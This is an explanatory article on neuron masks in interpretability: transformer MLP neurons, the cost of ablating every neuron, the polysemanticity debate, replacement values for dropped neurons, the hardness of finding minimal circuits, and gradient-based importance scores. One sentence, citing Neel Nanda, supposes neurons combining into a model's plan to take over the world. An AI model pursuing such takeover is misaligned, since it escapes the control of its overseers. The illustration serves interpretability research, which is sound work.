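# Neuron masks in interpretability: studying a small set of neurons in a large network, and what is lost

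## Neurons in a large model and the cost of examining them all

A neuron mask is a list of numbers, one for each neuron in a neural network, that marks which neurons a researcher keeps for study and which they drop. In the simplest form, every entry is one (keep) or zero (drop), though some methods allow values in between. Masks are used in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network computes internally. A modern language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and many of the experiments that would reveal what a neuron does take too much computation to repeat on every one.

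Researchers use the term "neuron mask" for two procedures. In the first, the network runs as usual and the researcher examines only the neurons the mask selects. In the second, the researcher also switches off every other neuron, which changes the computation under study. A result from the first procedure is not evidence that the selected neurons could perform the computation without the others.

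### What a neuron does in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that predicts how a text continues. The model first splits the text into tokens (words, fragments of words or punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta that interpretability researchers often use, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

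These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that at the end of "The capital of Texas is" the model can use the fact that "Texas" came earlier. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector at a position. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. If $r_i$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, and $a_i$ and $m_i$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP, then

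$$r_i = r_{i-1} + a_i + m_i$$

After the last layer, the model converts the total into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next.

Neurons are the hidden units inside the MLP. In Llama and most other recent models the MLP is gated, which means that each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream $x$ (after a rescaling step) and multiplies them:

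$$h = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x) \times (u \cdot x)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are lists of weights specific to this neuron, and each reading is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in $x$. SiLU returns nearly its input when the input is large and positive, and nearly zero when it is large and negative, so the first reading works as a gate. For example, when the second reading is −2 and the gate reading is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86 and the neuron's activation $h$ is about −5.7. If the gate reading is −6 instead, SiLU gives about −0.015 and the activation is about 0.03.

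The neuron then adds $h \times w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is another list of 4,096 numbers. Training fixes $w$, so only the size and sign of $h$ vary across prompts and tokens. A positive activation adds a multiple of $w$ and a negative activation subtracts one. Because the two can have quite different effects, some researchers count them separately, as the two poles of the neuron.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Neuron 2,760 of layer 28 has an open gate only when its activation is negative, so in practice it contributes $-w$, which raises the score of the token "John". It does this both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when the prompt asks about the author of the fourth Gospel.

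Some earlier comparisons used the 4,096 numbers of the MLP's output instead of these hidden units. Each output number already combines contributions from all the neurons in the layer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits, meaning small sets of units that account for one behaviour, and found that circuits made of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than those made of output numbers. They suggest this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which encourages training to line up meaningful quantities with individual units. The MLP does not apply such a function to the individual output numbers.

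### What it costs to look at every neuron

Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so the model's 32 layers have 458,752 in total. Each neuron has one activation per token, so a 20-token prompt produces about 9.2 million activations. Recording them takes little extra compute because the model already computes them all in a single run.

Examining every neuron becomes slow when a researcher wants to know what each one causes. The direct test is ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with a neutral value and running the model again to see what changes. One prompt is rarely enough, because a neuron may matter for one sentence and not for another. Arora and colleagues use 300 pairs of sentences for each of their grammar tasks. Ablating each neuron on 300 prompts would take about 138 million runs, or 16 days of computing for one behaviour at a hypothetical 100 runs a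 second. Testing each neuron separately at each of 20 token positions would take most of a year.

Researchers can examine every neuron in a model if their question is narrow. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, a public database, researchers pushed each of one model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and asked the model only "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. The same sweep over 300 questions would need about 265 million replies.

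Tracing the connections between neurons is harder still. A neuron in an early layer changes the residual stream, which neurons in later layers take as input, so a full account of a behaviour has to include which neurons act on which. Among 458,752 neurons there are about 10<sup>11</sup> pairs. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two separate units, so a 20-token prompt has more than 10<sup>13</sup> pairs. They trace connections only after cutting the model down to the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores for the task, which leaves at most about 500,000 possible connections per prompt.

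The last cost is describing neurons in words and checking the descriptions, and writing them has become affordable. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2, which are units used in place of neurons, would cost $1,300 to $8,500 depending on the model that writes the descriptions. Earlier methods would cost roughly $200,000. Every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B already has an automatic description. According to Arora and colleagues, a language model drafted 20 candidates per neuron, and a second model selected the one from which it could best predict the neuron's real activations.

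A description can pass that kind of test and still leave out something important. The description of neuron 2,760 covers the texts that make it fire but does not mention "John". Better checks need more experiments on each neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave a judge model only the written description and asked it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. They also had a model simulate the neuron token by token, and measured how much the simulated activations could repair the damage from ablating the neuron.

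A shortlist shrinks all of this work:

| Task | All 458,752 neurons | Shortlist of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations to inspect, 20-token prompt | 9.2 million | 20,000 |
| Ablation runs, 300 prompts | 138 million | 300,000 |
| Pairs of neurons to test for a connection | about 10<sup>11</sup> | about 500,000 |
| Descriptions to write and check | 458,752 | 1,000 |

At 100 runs a second, ablating only the chosen thousand neurons takes 50 minutes, compared with 16 days for all 458,752. This shortens the ablation step only if the researcher has a faster way to pick the thousand than ablating every neuron.

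### Whether a single neuron has a readable meaning

A short list of neurons is most useful if a person can interpret them, and for several years much of the field doubted that anyone could. The problem was that a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In the best-known case, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

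Researchers had similar trouble with language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect more than 100 properties of text in seven models, using only a few neurons at a time. In the early layers, they found neurons that each fired on many unrelated phrases, so a compound such as "social security" could be recognised only from several neurons together. In the middle layers, they found neurons that appeared to track a single property, such as whether the text is Python code.

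The leading explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons and spreads each concept over several. The two terms are easily confused, and the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is a hypothesis about its cause. If the hypothesis holds, a mask of only a few neurons will miss much of any concept that is spread thinly, and those neurons will also represent concepts unrelated to the behaviour under study.

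Many researchers responded by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of studying neurons. An SAE is a second network that converts a vector from inside the model into a much longer list of learned features, nearly all of them zero on any given token, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. A team at Anthropic (2023), which judged the neuron a poor unit for human understanding, helped establish the method. Arora and colleagues list its drawbacks. The rebuilt vector never quite matches the original, which leaves an error that no feature explains; a concept can split across several features; and the SAE requires training. SAEs also still leave researchers with many units to examine. Those in their comparison had eight features for every number in the vector, or 32,768 per layer, which comes to more than a million over 32 layers.

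In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons on weak evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had contributed to some of that evidence, including a 2023 OpenAI project that found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. Cammarata interprets the cat-and-car neuron as detecting a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. The essay calls the general pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones during training. One neuron began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up firing on "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

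Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these estimates are rough, because they depend on the cut-off for weak activations, which tend to bring in looser associations, and on what a person is willing to call one job.

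The jump from 1.7% to 90% is also not a like-for-like comparison, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the 307,200-neuron model behind the 2023 figure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives Cammarata's new estimate for that model as about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Because the network is the same, the difference must come from better tools and a different standard of success, but the two percentages alone don't show how much each contributed.

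A neuron can only add multiples of one vector, so Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, examined what that vector contributes on a given occasion. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The "John" neuron passes this narrow test because it adds "John" each time, even though it fires for both a hacking tool and the New Testament. The result should be reassuring to somebody who wants to know what removing a neuron will take away, but it is less helpful for describing when the neuron fires. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

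Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, define a neuron's meaning by its role in the computation, that is, by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. In a newer Qwen model, they found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest. They also found that the model depends mainly on strong activations, since ablating the weakest 92.2% raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

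Other researchers are not persuaded. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-authored the 2023 classifier study, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The 2023 study had already acknowledged that the label depends on what counts as a single feature, and with a broad enough description, almost any neuron could qualify. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, still treat polysemanticity as widespread. Their method sorts a neuron's activations into several meanings and predicts those activations better than methods that write a single explanation in one pass.

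The evidence suggests that most strong activations in recent models have an explanation a person can follow and a minority do not, so a shortlist of neurons is worth reading. This does not resolve Nanda's other worry, that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. Nanda's example, as the Hindustan Times reports it, is a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Finding such effects requires examining combinations of neurons, and a shortlist of 1,000 neurons covers only about one in every 200,000 pairs.

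## What a neuron mask does, and what replaces a dropped neuron

A shortlist leaves open what the network should do with the neurons that are not on it. The usual answer is a formula that applies to each neuron separately. Let $h_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$ at some token. Its mask value $m_j$ is 1 if the researcher keeps the neuron and 0 if the researcher drops it. The replacement value $b_j$ is a number that stands in for the activation of a dropped neuron. The masked network then uses

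$$h'_j = m_j h_j + (1 - m_j)\, b_j$$

in place of $h_j$. A kept neuron outputs its own activation, a dropped neuron outputs $b_j$, and either way the layer goes on to add $h'_j \times w_j$ to the residual stream.

The formula also works for mask values between 0 and 1, which blend the neuron's activation with its replacement value. At 0.5, a neuron with an activation of −1.0 and a replacement value of 0.2 outputs −0.4. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses such blends on the connections between a model's components. Blends mostly help when an optimiser is searching for the mask, because it can adjust the values gradually instead of having to choose between 0 and 1.

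### An example with four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons, A to D, and a researcher keeps A and D. The researcher is studying the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right next token minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Suppose also that each neuron adds to the logit difference in proportion to its activation.

| | A | B | C | D | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
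| Effect of one unit of activation | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | |
| Average activation over many texts | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Activation, full network | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Activation, dropped neurons at zero | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Activation, dropped neurons at their average | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 |

The last two rows use the same mask, but A and D appear to account for less than half of the behaviour when the dropped neurons are set to zero, and for most of it when they are set to their averages. Nearly all of the gap comes from neuron C. Its activation stays close to 1.9 on every text, so it holds little information about this prompt, but the network relies on it being there. Setting C to zero removes that steady contribution, while setting it to its average preserves it. Neuron B responds to this prompt, and both replacements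 remove its response.

In real networks, dropped neurons also affect kept ones. Suppose a kept neuron in a later layer has a gate reading of 3 and a second reading of −2, so its activation is about −5.7. If neuron C supplies 2 of the 3 units in the gate reading, setting C to zero lowers the reading to 1 and shrinks the activation to about −1.5. Setting C to its average instead gives an activation of about −5.5. A mask value of 1 therefore guarantees only that a neuron computes in the normal way from whatever input it receives, and its activation can still change a great deal.

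### What selection and ablation allow a researcher to say

The formula applies only to ablation. In selection, all four neurons output their own activations, the logit difference stays at 4.0, and the mask only determines which neurons' activations the researcher records.

Selection supports claims about the selected neurons. The researcher can report that A had an activation of 3.0 on this prompt, that it directly added 1.5 to the logit difference, and, after looking at enough other text, what tends to make it fire. These findings don't show that A and D could produce the answer without B and C, which weren't selected but supplied 2.4 of the 4.0. They also don't show that the model needs A, because neurons in later layers might compensate if A stopped firing. Only an intervention on A would show whether they do.

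In an ablation, researchers can replace the activations of neurons off the list to measure how much of the behaviour the listed neurons can support, or replace those of the listed neurons to measure how much the model depends on them. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) takes the second approach. It sets the activation of every detected neuron to zero and leaves all other neurons unchanged, so each detected neuron stops adding its vector $w$. Doing this to A and D in the example would leave a logit difference of 2.4.

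Arora and colleagues score the neurons while the network runs normally and keep those with the highest scores. They then ablate the rest by setting them to their average activations, and measure how much of the model's preference for the grammatical verb remains. The scores alone would have supported only the claim that certain neurons appear influential. The ablation supports the stronger claim that a particular set can preserve most of the preference, though only with those averages in place and on sentences of that type.

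### One mask for the model, the task, the prompt or the token

Masks also differ in scope. The broadest kind is a single list of neurons to keep, used for the whole model on every input. If a neuron matters only for Python code, such a mask must either keep it for French poetry too or drop it even when the model writes Python.

Some masks cover only one task. For each grammar task, Arora and colleagues average each neuron's score over 300 pairs of sentences, keep the neurons with the highest averages and test the set on 40 held-out pairs. Their mask has a separate entry for each neuron at each token position, so it can keep a neuron at the subject noun and drop the same neuron one word later. This makes sense only because all the sentences in a task follow one template, so a given position plays the same role each time. Averaging can also exclude neurons that matter in only a few pairs. A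 neuron that scores high in 10 of the 300 pairs and zero in the rest gets a thirtieth of the average it would get from those 10 alone, and may not be kept.

Using a separate mask for each prompt avoids the averaging. Arora and colleagues do this for questions about state capitals, tracing the neurons behind each question individually. Each result explains only one answer. To explain how the model answers these questions in general, a researcher has to compare the neurons found for many questions, and together these may far outnumber the neurons found for any one question.

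The narrowest mask changes at every token. Tigges and colleagues used one to ablate weak activations, which raised prediction error by 2.9%. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a forum post that examines the result, reports that the mask keeps the activations of the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and sets the others to zero.

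The strongest 320 neurons in a layer are different on every token, so studying only 320 neurons per layer is not enough. If each neuron in an ordinary layer of 4,096 has the same 7.8% chance of being among the strongest 320 on any given token, the chance that it is not among them on 100 tokens in a row is $0.922^{100}$, or about 0.0003. After a few sentences of text, only about one neuron in the layer would never have been among the strongest 320.

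Real neurons are not interchangeable in this way, and some are selected far more often than others. Still, the findings of Tigges and colleagues point in the same direction. They report that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are at the extremes of their own range, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Every neuron has such extremes, so this rule lets a researcher concentrate on roughly 6% of each neuron's activations but barely reduces the number of neurons to study.

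Models also need many neurons on a single token. The inneratom-ai study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep per token if its prediction error could rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-MLP models, by a factor of 1.4 in Granite to 6.1 in Qwen3. The 7.8% figure for the mixture-of-experts model leaves out a shared expert, which processes every token and which the rule does not touch. With that expert's neurons included, the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons.

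### What to put in a dropped neuron's place

Zero is the simplest replacement value and removes everything the neuron adds to the residual stream. For a neuron like C, however, zero is a very unusual value, so the later layers receive a residual stream unlike those in training. Researchers call such states off-distribution or out-of-distribution. The model may then perform poorly for reasons unrelated to the information the neuron carried.

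The average avoids this problem for C but not for every neuron. If a neuron outputs 0 on half of all texts and 4 on the other half, its average is 2, which it never outputs. Even when each average is an ordinary value for its neuron, replacing thousands of neurons at once can create a combination of values that no text would produce.

Resampling replaces a dropped neuron's activation with the one it had on another, randomly chosen input. The neuron really does output this value, but on a different prompt. If the other input was about football, the dropped neurons will contribute evidence of football when the network processes a prompt about grammar.

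A counterfactual replacement also comes from another input, but one the researcher writes for the purpose. In a standard test, the prompt says that Mary and John went to a store and stops just before naming the person Mary gave an apple to. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, continues it with "John". The counterfactual input is the same sentence with other names chosen at random, so the replacement activations carry the same information except for who is involved. Li and Janson regard this as the best of the earlier methods where it is available. They object that someone has to devise matching inputs for each task, which may be impossible for more general behaviours, and that the replacement activations still carry information about the original prompt because the two sentences share most of their words.

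Their analysis separates two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information the neuron carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. This may lead later layers to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the other neurons' contributions and produce activations that never arose in training. Only deletion reflects how much the neuron matters, but an experiment measures the combined effect of both.

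To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least harm. If $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the neuron fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are, then the optimal replacement is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a D(a), \qquad D(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))\big]$$

By definition, no constant does less harm than $a^*$, including zero and the average. Resampling draws its value at random without regard to the prompt, so its expected harm is an average of $D(a)$ over the values it might draw, which cannot be lower than the minimum, $D(a^*)$. Replacing the neuron with $a^*$ deletes as much information as these standard methods do, so any extra harm they do must come from spoofing. Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent, which gets close to $a^*$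 but isn't guaranteed to reach it.

The best constants depend on which other components the researcher drops, so each new mask needs its own fitting. Li and Janson acknowledge that this rules out search methods that test components one at a time. The method can also give the kept neurons too much credit, because the constants can contain information about the task even though they contain none about the individual prompt. If the right answer is always a person's name, a fitted constant can raise the scores of names in general, and the kept neurons will get credit for it. Averages over the task's own prompts carry the same risk to a lesser degree, since they aren't fitted to improve performance.

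### How much the choice changes the measured damage

The cleanest comparison holds the dropped units fixed and varies only what replaces them. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, did this in four models. Their "neurons" are units inside the attention layers, not MLP neurons. They dropped randomly chosen units in steps of 10% and tested each model after every step, using 100,000 tokens of ordinary text for the language models. In Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, dropping half of the units gave these results:

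| Replacement for the dropped units | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (full model) | 60.1% |
| The unit's most common value | 51.3% |
| The unit's average | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Activations from random characters | 27.0% |
| Activations from random tokens | 26.1% |
| Activations from generated text | 17.9% |

The same half of the units appears to contribute 9 or 42 points of accuracy, depending on what replaces their activations. Using each unit's average, its most common value or zero gives similar results, because most of these units have activations centred on zero and the three values are nearly the same. The resampled activations came from random or generated text. Drawing them from other prompts of the same kind would probably have reduced accuracy less.

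No replacement value was best in every case. In an image classifier, replacing dropped units with zero, the average or the most common value gave statistically indistinguishable results. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zero did the most damage of the three when 50% of the units were dropped, but the least when 90% were dropped.

Li and Janson found larger gaps on the sentences about Mary and John. They ablated the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time. For the median component, replacing the output with zero caused about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant. Resampling caused nearly six times as much, and the average about three times. By the argument above, most of the damage from the standard methods on this task is spoofing. These components are much larger than single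 neurons, so the ratios may not carry over to MLP neurons.

The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual replacement. The correlation was 0.59 for zero, 0.83 for the average and 0.91 for the optimal constant, where 1 would mean identical order.

The choice of replacement can also change how good a whole circuit looks. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for the Mary and John task by hand. With average, resampled or counterfactual replacements, an automated search found circuits with fewer connections that did 84–85% less damage than the handmade one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage.

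Removing neurons sometimes improves the ability they were expected to support. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) picked out the 1% of MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B whose firing was most concentrated on particular emotions or rhetorical devices. Setting these neurons to zero raised the model's accuracy at recognising eight of the ten categories, by 10.7 points for humour. Mean substitution, which here used the average activation of the other neurons in the layer, raised accuracy in seven. That average may be very different from the neuron's own. They hypothesise that other pathways in the model take over when a neuron is silenced.

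Their remedy is to weaken the neurons without silencing them, by setting the mask to a value between 0 and 1 and using zero as the replacement. Accuracy then fell in all ten categories, by between 4 and 14 points. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the method also chooses its neurons by a different rule. In addition, whenever accuracy on a development set fails to fall, the method tightens the choice of neurons and increases the weakening, so it will usually find a setting that lowers accuracy.

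Another way to deal with the off-distribution problem is to try to cancel it out. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) zero the parts of a model that a scoring method ranks lowest, then separately zero an equal number that it ranks highest, and take the difference in prediction error. They argue that any general disruption from zeroing affects both versions and drops out of the difference. They also confirm that a random ranking gives a difference near zero or below it. This is a good check, but the cancellation is probably incomplete. Zeroing a unit that normally has large outputs moves the model further from familiar states than zeroing one with small outputs, and a scoring method may well rank the units with large outputs highest. Some of the difference could then come from the general disruption.

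### Pruning, and masks on other parts of the network

A neuron mask resembles pruning, in which engineers delete parts of a model to make it cheaper to run. *TENP* (2026), a pruning method for mixture-of-experts models, scores the neurons in each expert, keeps the top ones and replaces the expert's weight matrices with smaller ones that leave out the rest. Masking the same neurons with zeros would give the same outputs but save no computation, because the model would still use the full matrices to calculate every activation before the mask discards it. Pruning also has a different aim. It should keep the model good at everything its users want, but nobody has to understand the remaining neurons. In interpretability, a mask can succeed even if it preserves one behaviour and ruins the others.

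Masks on weights can look like neuron masks, partly because researchers use the word "neuron" for both. Eswar and colleagues use it for one row of any weight matrix in the attention layers or the MLP, and they drop a neuron by setting its row to zero. The effect depends on the matrix. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, one computed from its gate weights $g$ and the other from its weights $u$, which are rows of two separate matrices. Zeroing either row makes the activation zero on every input, which is the same as zero ablation of that neuron. A third matrix turns the activations into the MLP's output, and each of its rows produces one output number. Zeroing one of these rows removes a small part of what every neuron in the layer contributes but drops no neuron. These changes are part of the saved model, so they apply to every prompt and cannot vary by task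 or token.

Masks can also cover attention heads or connections. For an attention head, the replacement value is a whole vector. When Li and Janson drop the connection between two components, only the receiving component gets the replacement, and every other component still gets the original output.

An SAE rebuilds the vector with some error, so even a mask that keeps every SAE feature changes the network unless the researcher adds that error back in. Arora and colleagues treat the error as an extra unit and keep it whenever its score is high enough, so a circuit of SAE features may include a component that nobody can interpret. A neuron mask doesn't need this correction, because setting every entry to 1 returns the original network exactly.

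## Ranking neurons by importance

The surest way to choose a mask would be to test every possible one by ablating the neurons it drops, then pick the smallest mask that preserves the behaviour. But a network with $N$ neurons has $2^N$ masks, because each neuron is either kept or dropped. A toy network of 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion masks, which would take about 350 years to test at 100 runs a second. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so its number of masks has more than 138,000 digits.

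### Why there is no general shortcut

A route planner can find the shortest path without checking every route. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that a similar shortcut for finding the smallest mask is very unlikely to exist for neural networks in general. They studied multi-layer perceptrons. In one version of the problem, the task is to find a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the network's output on one input after the researcher removes all the other neurons.

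They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set is quick, because it only takes one run of the reduced network. But an algorithm that quickly found such a set in every network could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

Finding the smallest set remains hard even when the network is shallow. It also remains hard if the researcher will accept a set that is a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest, or wants to get steadily closer to the smallest size by spending more computing time. Requiring the set to work on every possible input puts the problem in a class that theorists believe to be harder still. A researcher can translate the one-input version into a standard logic problem for which good software exists, but the all-inputs version probably has no efficient translation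 of that kind. Finding the smallest set whose removal changes the output is also NP-complete, so it is hard in the same way as the one-input version.

It is easy to find a set of neurons that is sufficient for a network's output and includes at least one neuron the set cannot do without. Adolfi and colleagues call such a set quasi-minimal. A researcher can find one by removing neurons one after another, in any order, until the output changes. The set that remained just before the change is sufficient, and the neuron whose removal caused the change is one that the set needs. The guarantee covers only that neuron, and thousands of others in the set may contribute nothing.

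*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines two standards between quasi-minimal and smallest. A set that meets the researcher's requirement is locally minimal if removing any single member makes it fail, and subset-minimal if removing any group of one or more members makes it fail. The two can differ when neurons cancel each other's effects. Suppose neuron A adds 4 to the logit difference, B adds 3 and C subtracts 3, and the researcher requires a total between 3 and 5. Removing A, B or C alone gives 0, 1 or 7, so the set is locally minimal. Removing B and C together leaves 4, so it is not subset-minimal. A circuit that a paper reports as "minimal" could be minimal by any of these four standards.

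These results also bear on automated searches that delete one component at a time whenever the damage is small. Such a search runs quickly, so it probably doesn't solve the hard problem. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it tends to find quasi-minimal sets, which would explain why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the search settings.

The theorems describe the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues leave this open, though they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. In practice, researchers avoid the search by scoring each neuron separately and keeping the highest-scoring ones, which takes $N$ scores instead of $2^N$ tests.

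### Scores that need no gradients

The cheapest score uses only the network's weights. If $W_{ji}$ are the $d$ weights in one of neuron $j$'s lists, its weight magnitude is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |W_{ji}|$$

Ranking neurons by their weights alone requires no data, so a neuron gets the same score whether the researcher is studying grammar or arithmetic. The ranking therefore can't produce a mask for a particular task.

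Average activation uses data but ignores the output. The researcher runs the network on a sample of text and averages the size of each neuron's activation over prompts $x$ and tokens $t$:

$$s_j = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,|h_j(x,t)|\,\big]$$

A neuron that is always strongly active gets a high score even if it carries no information about the task. Comparing two kinds of input corrects for this. Arora and colleagues pair each sentence with one that differs only in the number of the noun, such as "The parents" and "The parent". If $x$ is the original and $x'$ its partner, the activation difference is

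$$\Delta h_j = h_j(x) - h_j(x')$$

Anything the two sentences share, such as being in English, cancels out. This leaves neurons that respond to the difference between the sentences, though later layers may not use that response.

Only an intervention measures use directly. Let $F(x)$ be the logit difference on prompt $x$. One-at-a-time ablation sets neuron $j$ to its replacement value $b_j$, leaves the others alone and records the drop:

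$$s_j = F(x) - F(x;\, h_j = b_j)$$

The four-neuron layer from the previous section shows how much the choice of score matters.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of activation on this prompt | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | A, C |
| Distance of activation from its average | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | A, B |
| Drop when set to zero | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 | C, A |
| Drop when set to its average | 1.3 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.08 | A, B |

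Neuron C, whose activation barely varies between texts, ranks first or third depending on the value that replaces its activation. Both rankings are valid, so a researcher has to decide whether the mask should keep every neuron the network relies on or only those that respond to this prompt.

### Scores from gradients

Ablating each neuron takes one run per neuron per prompt. Gradients avoid this. The gradient $\partial F/\partial h_j$ is the rate at which the logit difference changes as neuron $j$'s activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass, which works through the network from output to input, computes it for all neurons at once. Multiplying the rate by the distance to the replacement value estimates what ablation would do:

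$$s_j = (h_j - b_j)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}$$

With a replacement value of zero, this score is activation times gradient. It reproduces the ablation scores exactly in the four-neuron example because the effects there are linear, but real networks are nonlinear. Suppose later layers use a neuron's signal only up to a ceiling, so that $F = 4 \times \min(h, 1)$, and the neuron's activation $h$ is 3. Setting it to zero would lower $F$ from 4 to 0. But a small change near 3 has no effect, so the gradient and the score are both zero.

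Integrated Gradients (IG) deals with the ceiling by measuring the gradient at several points on the way from the replacement value to the real activation, and averaging:

$$s_j = (h_j - b_j)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{h_j = b_j + \frac{i}{n}(h_j - b_j)}$$

With ten steps from 0 to 3, the points are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on. The gradient is 4 at the three points below the ceiling and 0 at the other seven. The average gradient is 1.2, so the score is 3.6, close to the true 4. More steps would bring it closer.

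Running ten IG steps for each neuron separately would take more compute than ablating it. IG saves compute only when the researcher moves many neurons along the path together and collects all their gradients from the same backward passes. Each score then describes a neuron's effect while its neighbours are also partly switched off. Arora and colleagues list several versions of IG. One interpolates the activations inside the network, and others interpolate the input and recompute the activations. These versions may give different scores, so naming Integrated Gradients does not fully specify how a score was computed.

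RelP, which Arora and colleagues use for most of their results, needs only one backward pass. It treats the network as if certain nonlinear parts were constants, fixed at the values they had on this prompt, and computes the gradient of that simplified network:

$$s_j = \Delta h_j\,\frac{\partial F_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial h_j}$$

Freezing replaces the local slope with the overall ratio of output to input. In the ceiling example, an activation of 3 produces an output of 4, so the frozen network has a slope of 4/3 everywhere, and the score is $3 \times 4/3 = 4$. In Llama, RelP freezes the divisor in each rescaling step, the weights that attention gives to earlier tokens, and the number between 0 and 1 by which SiLU multiplies its input, treating each as a constant.

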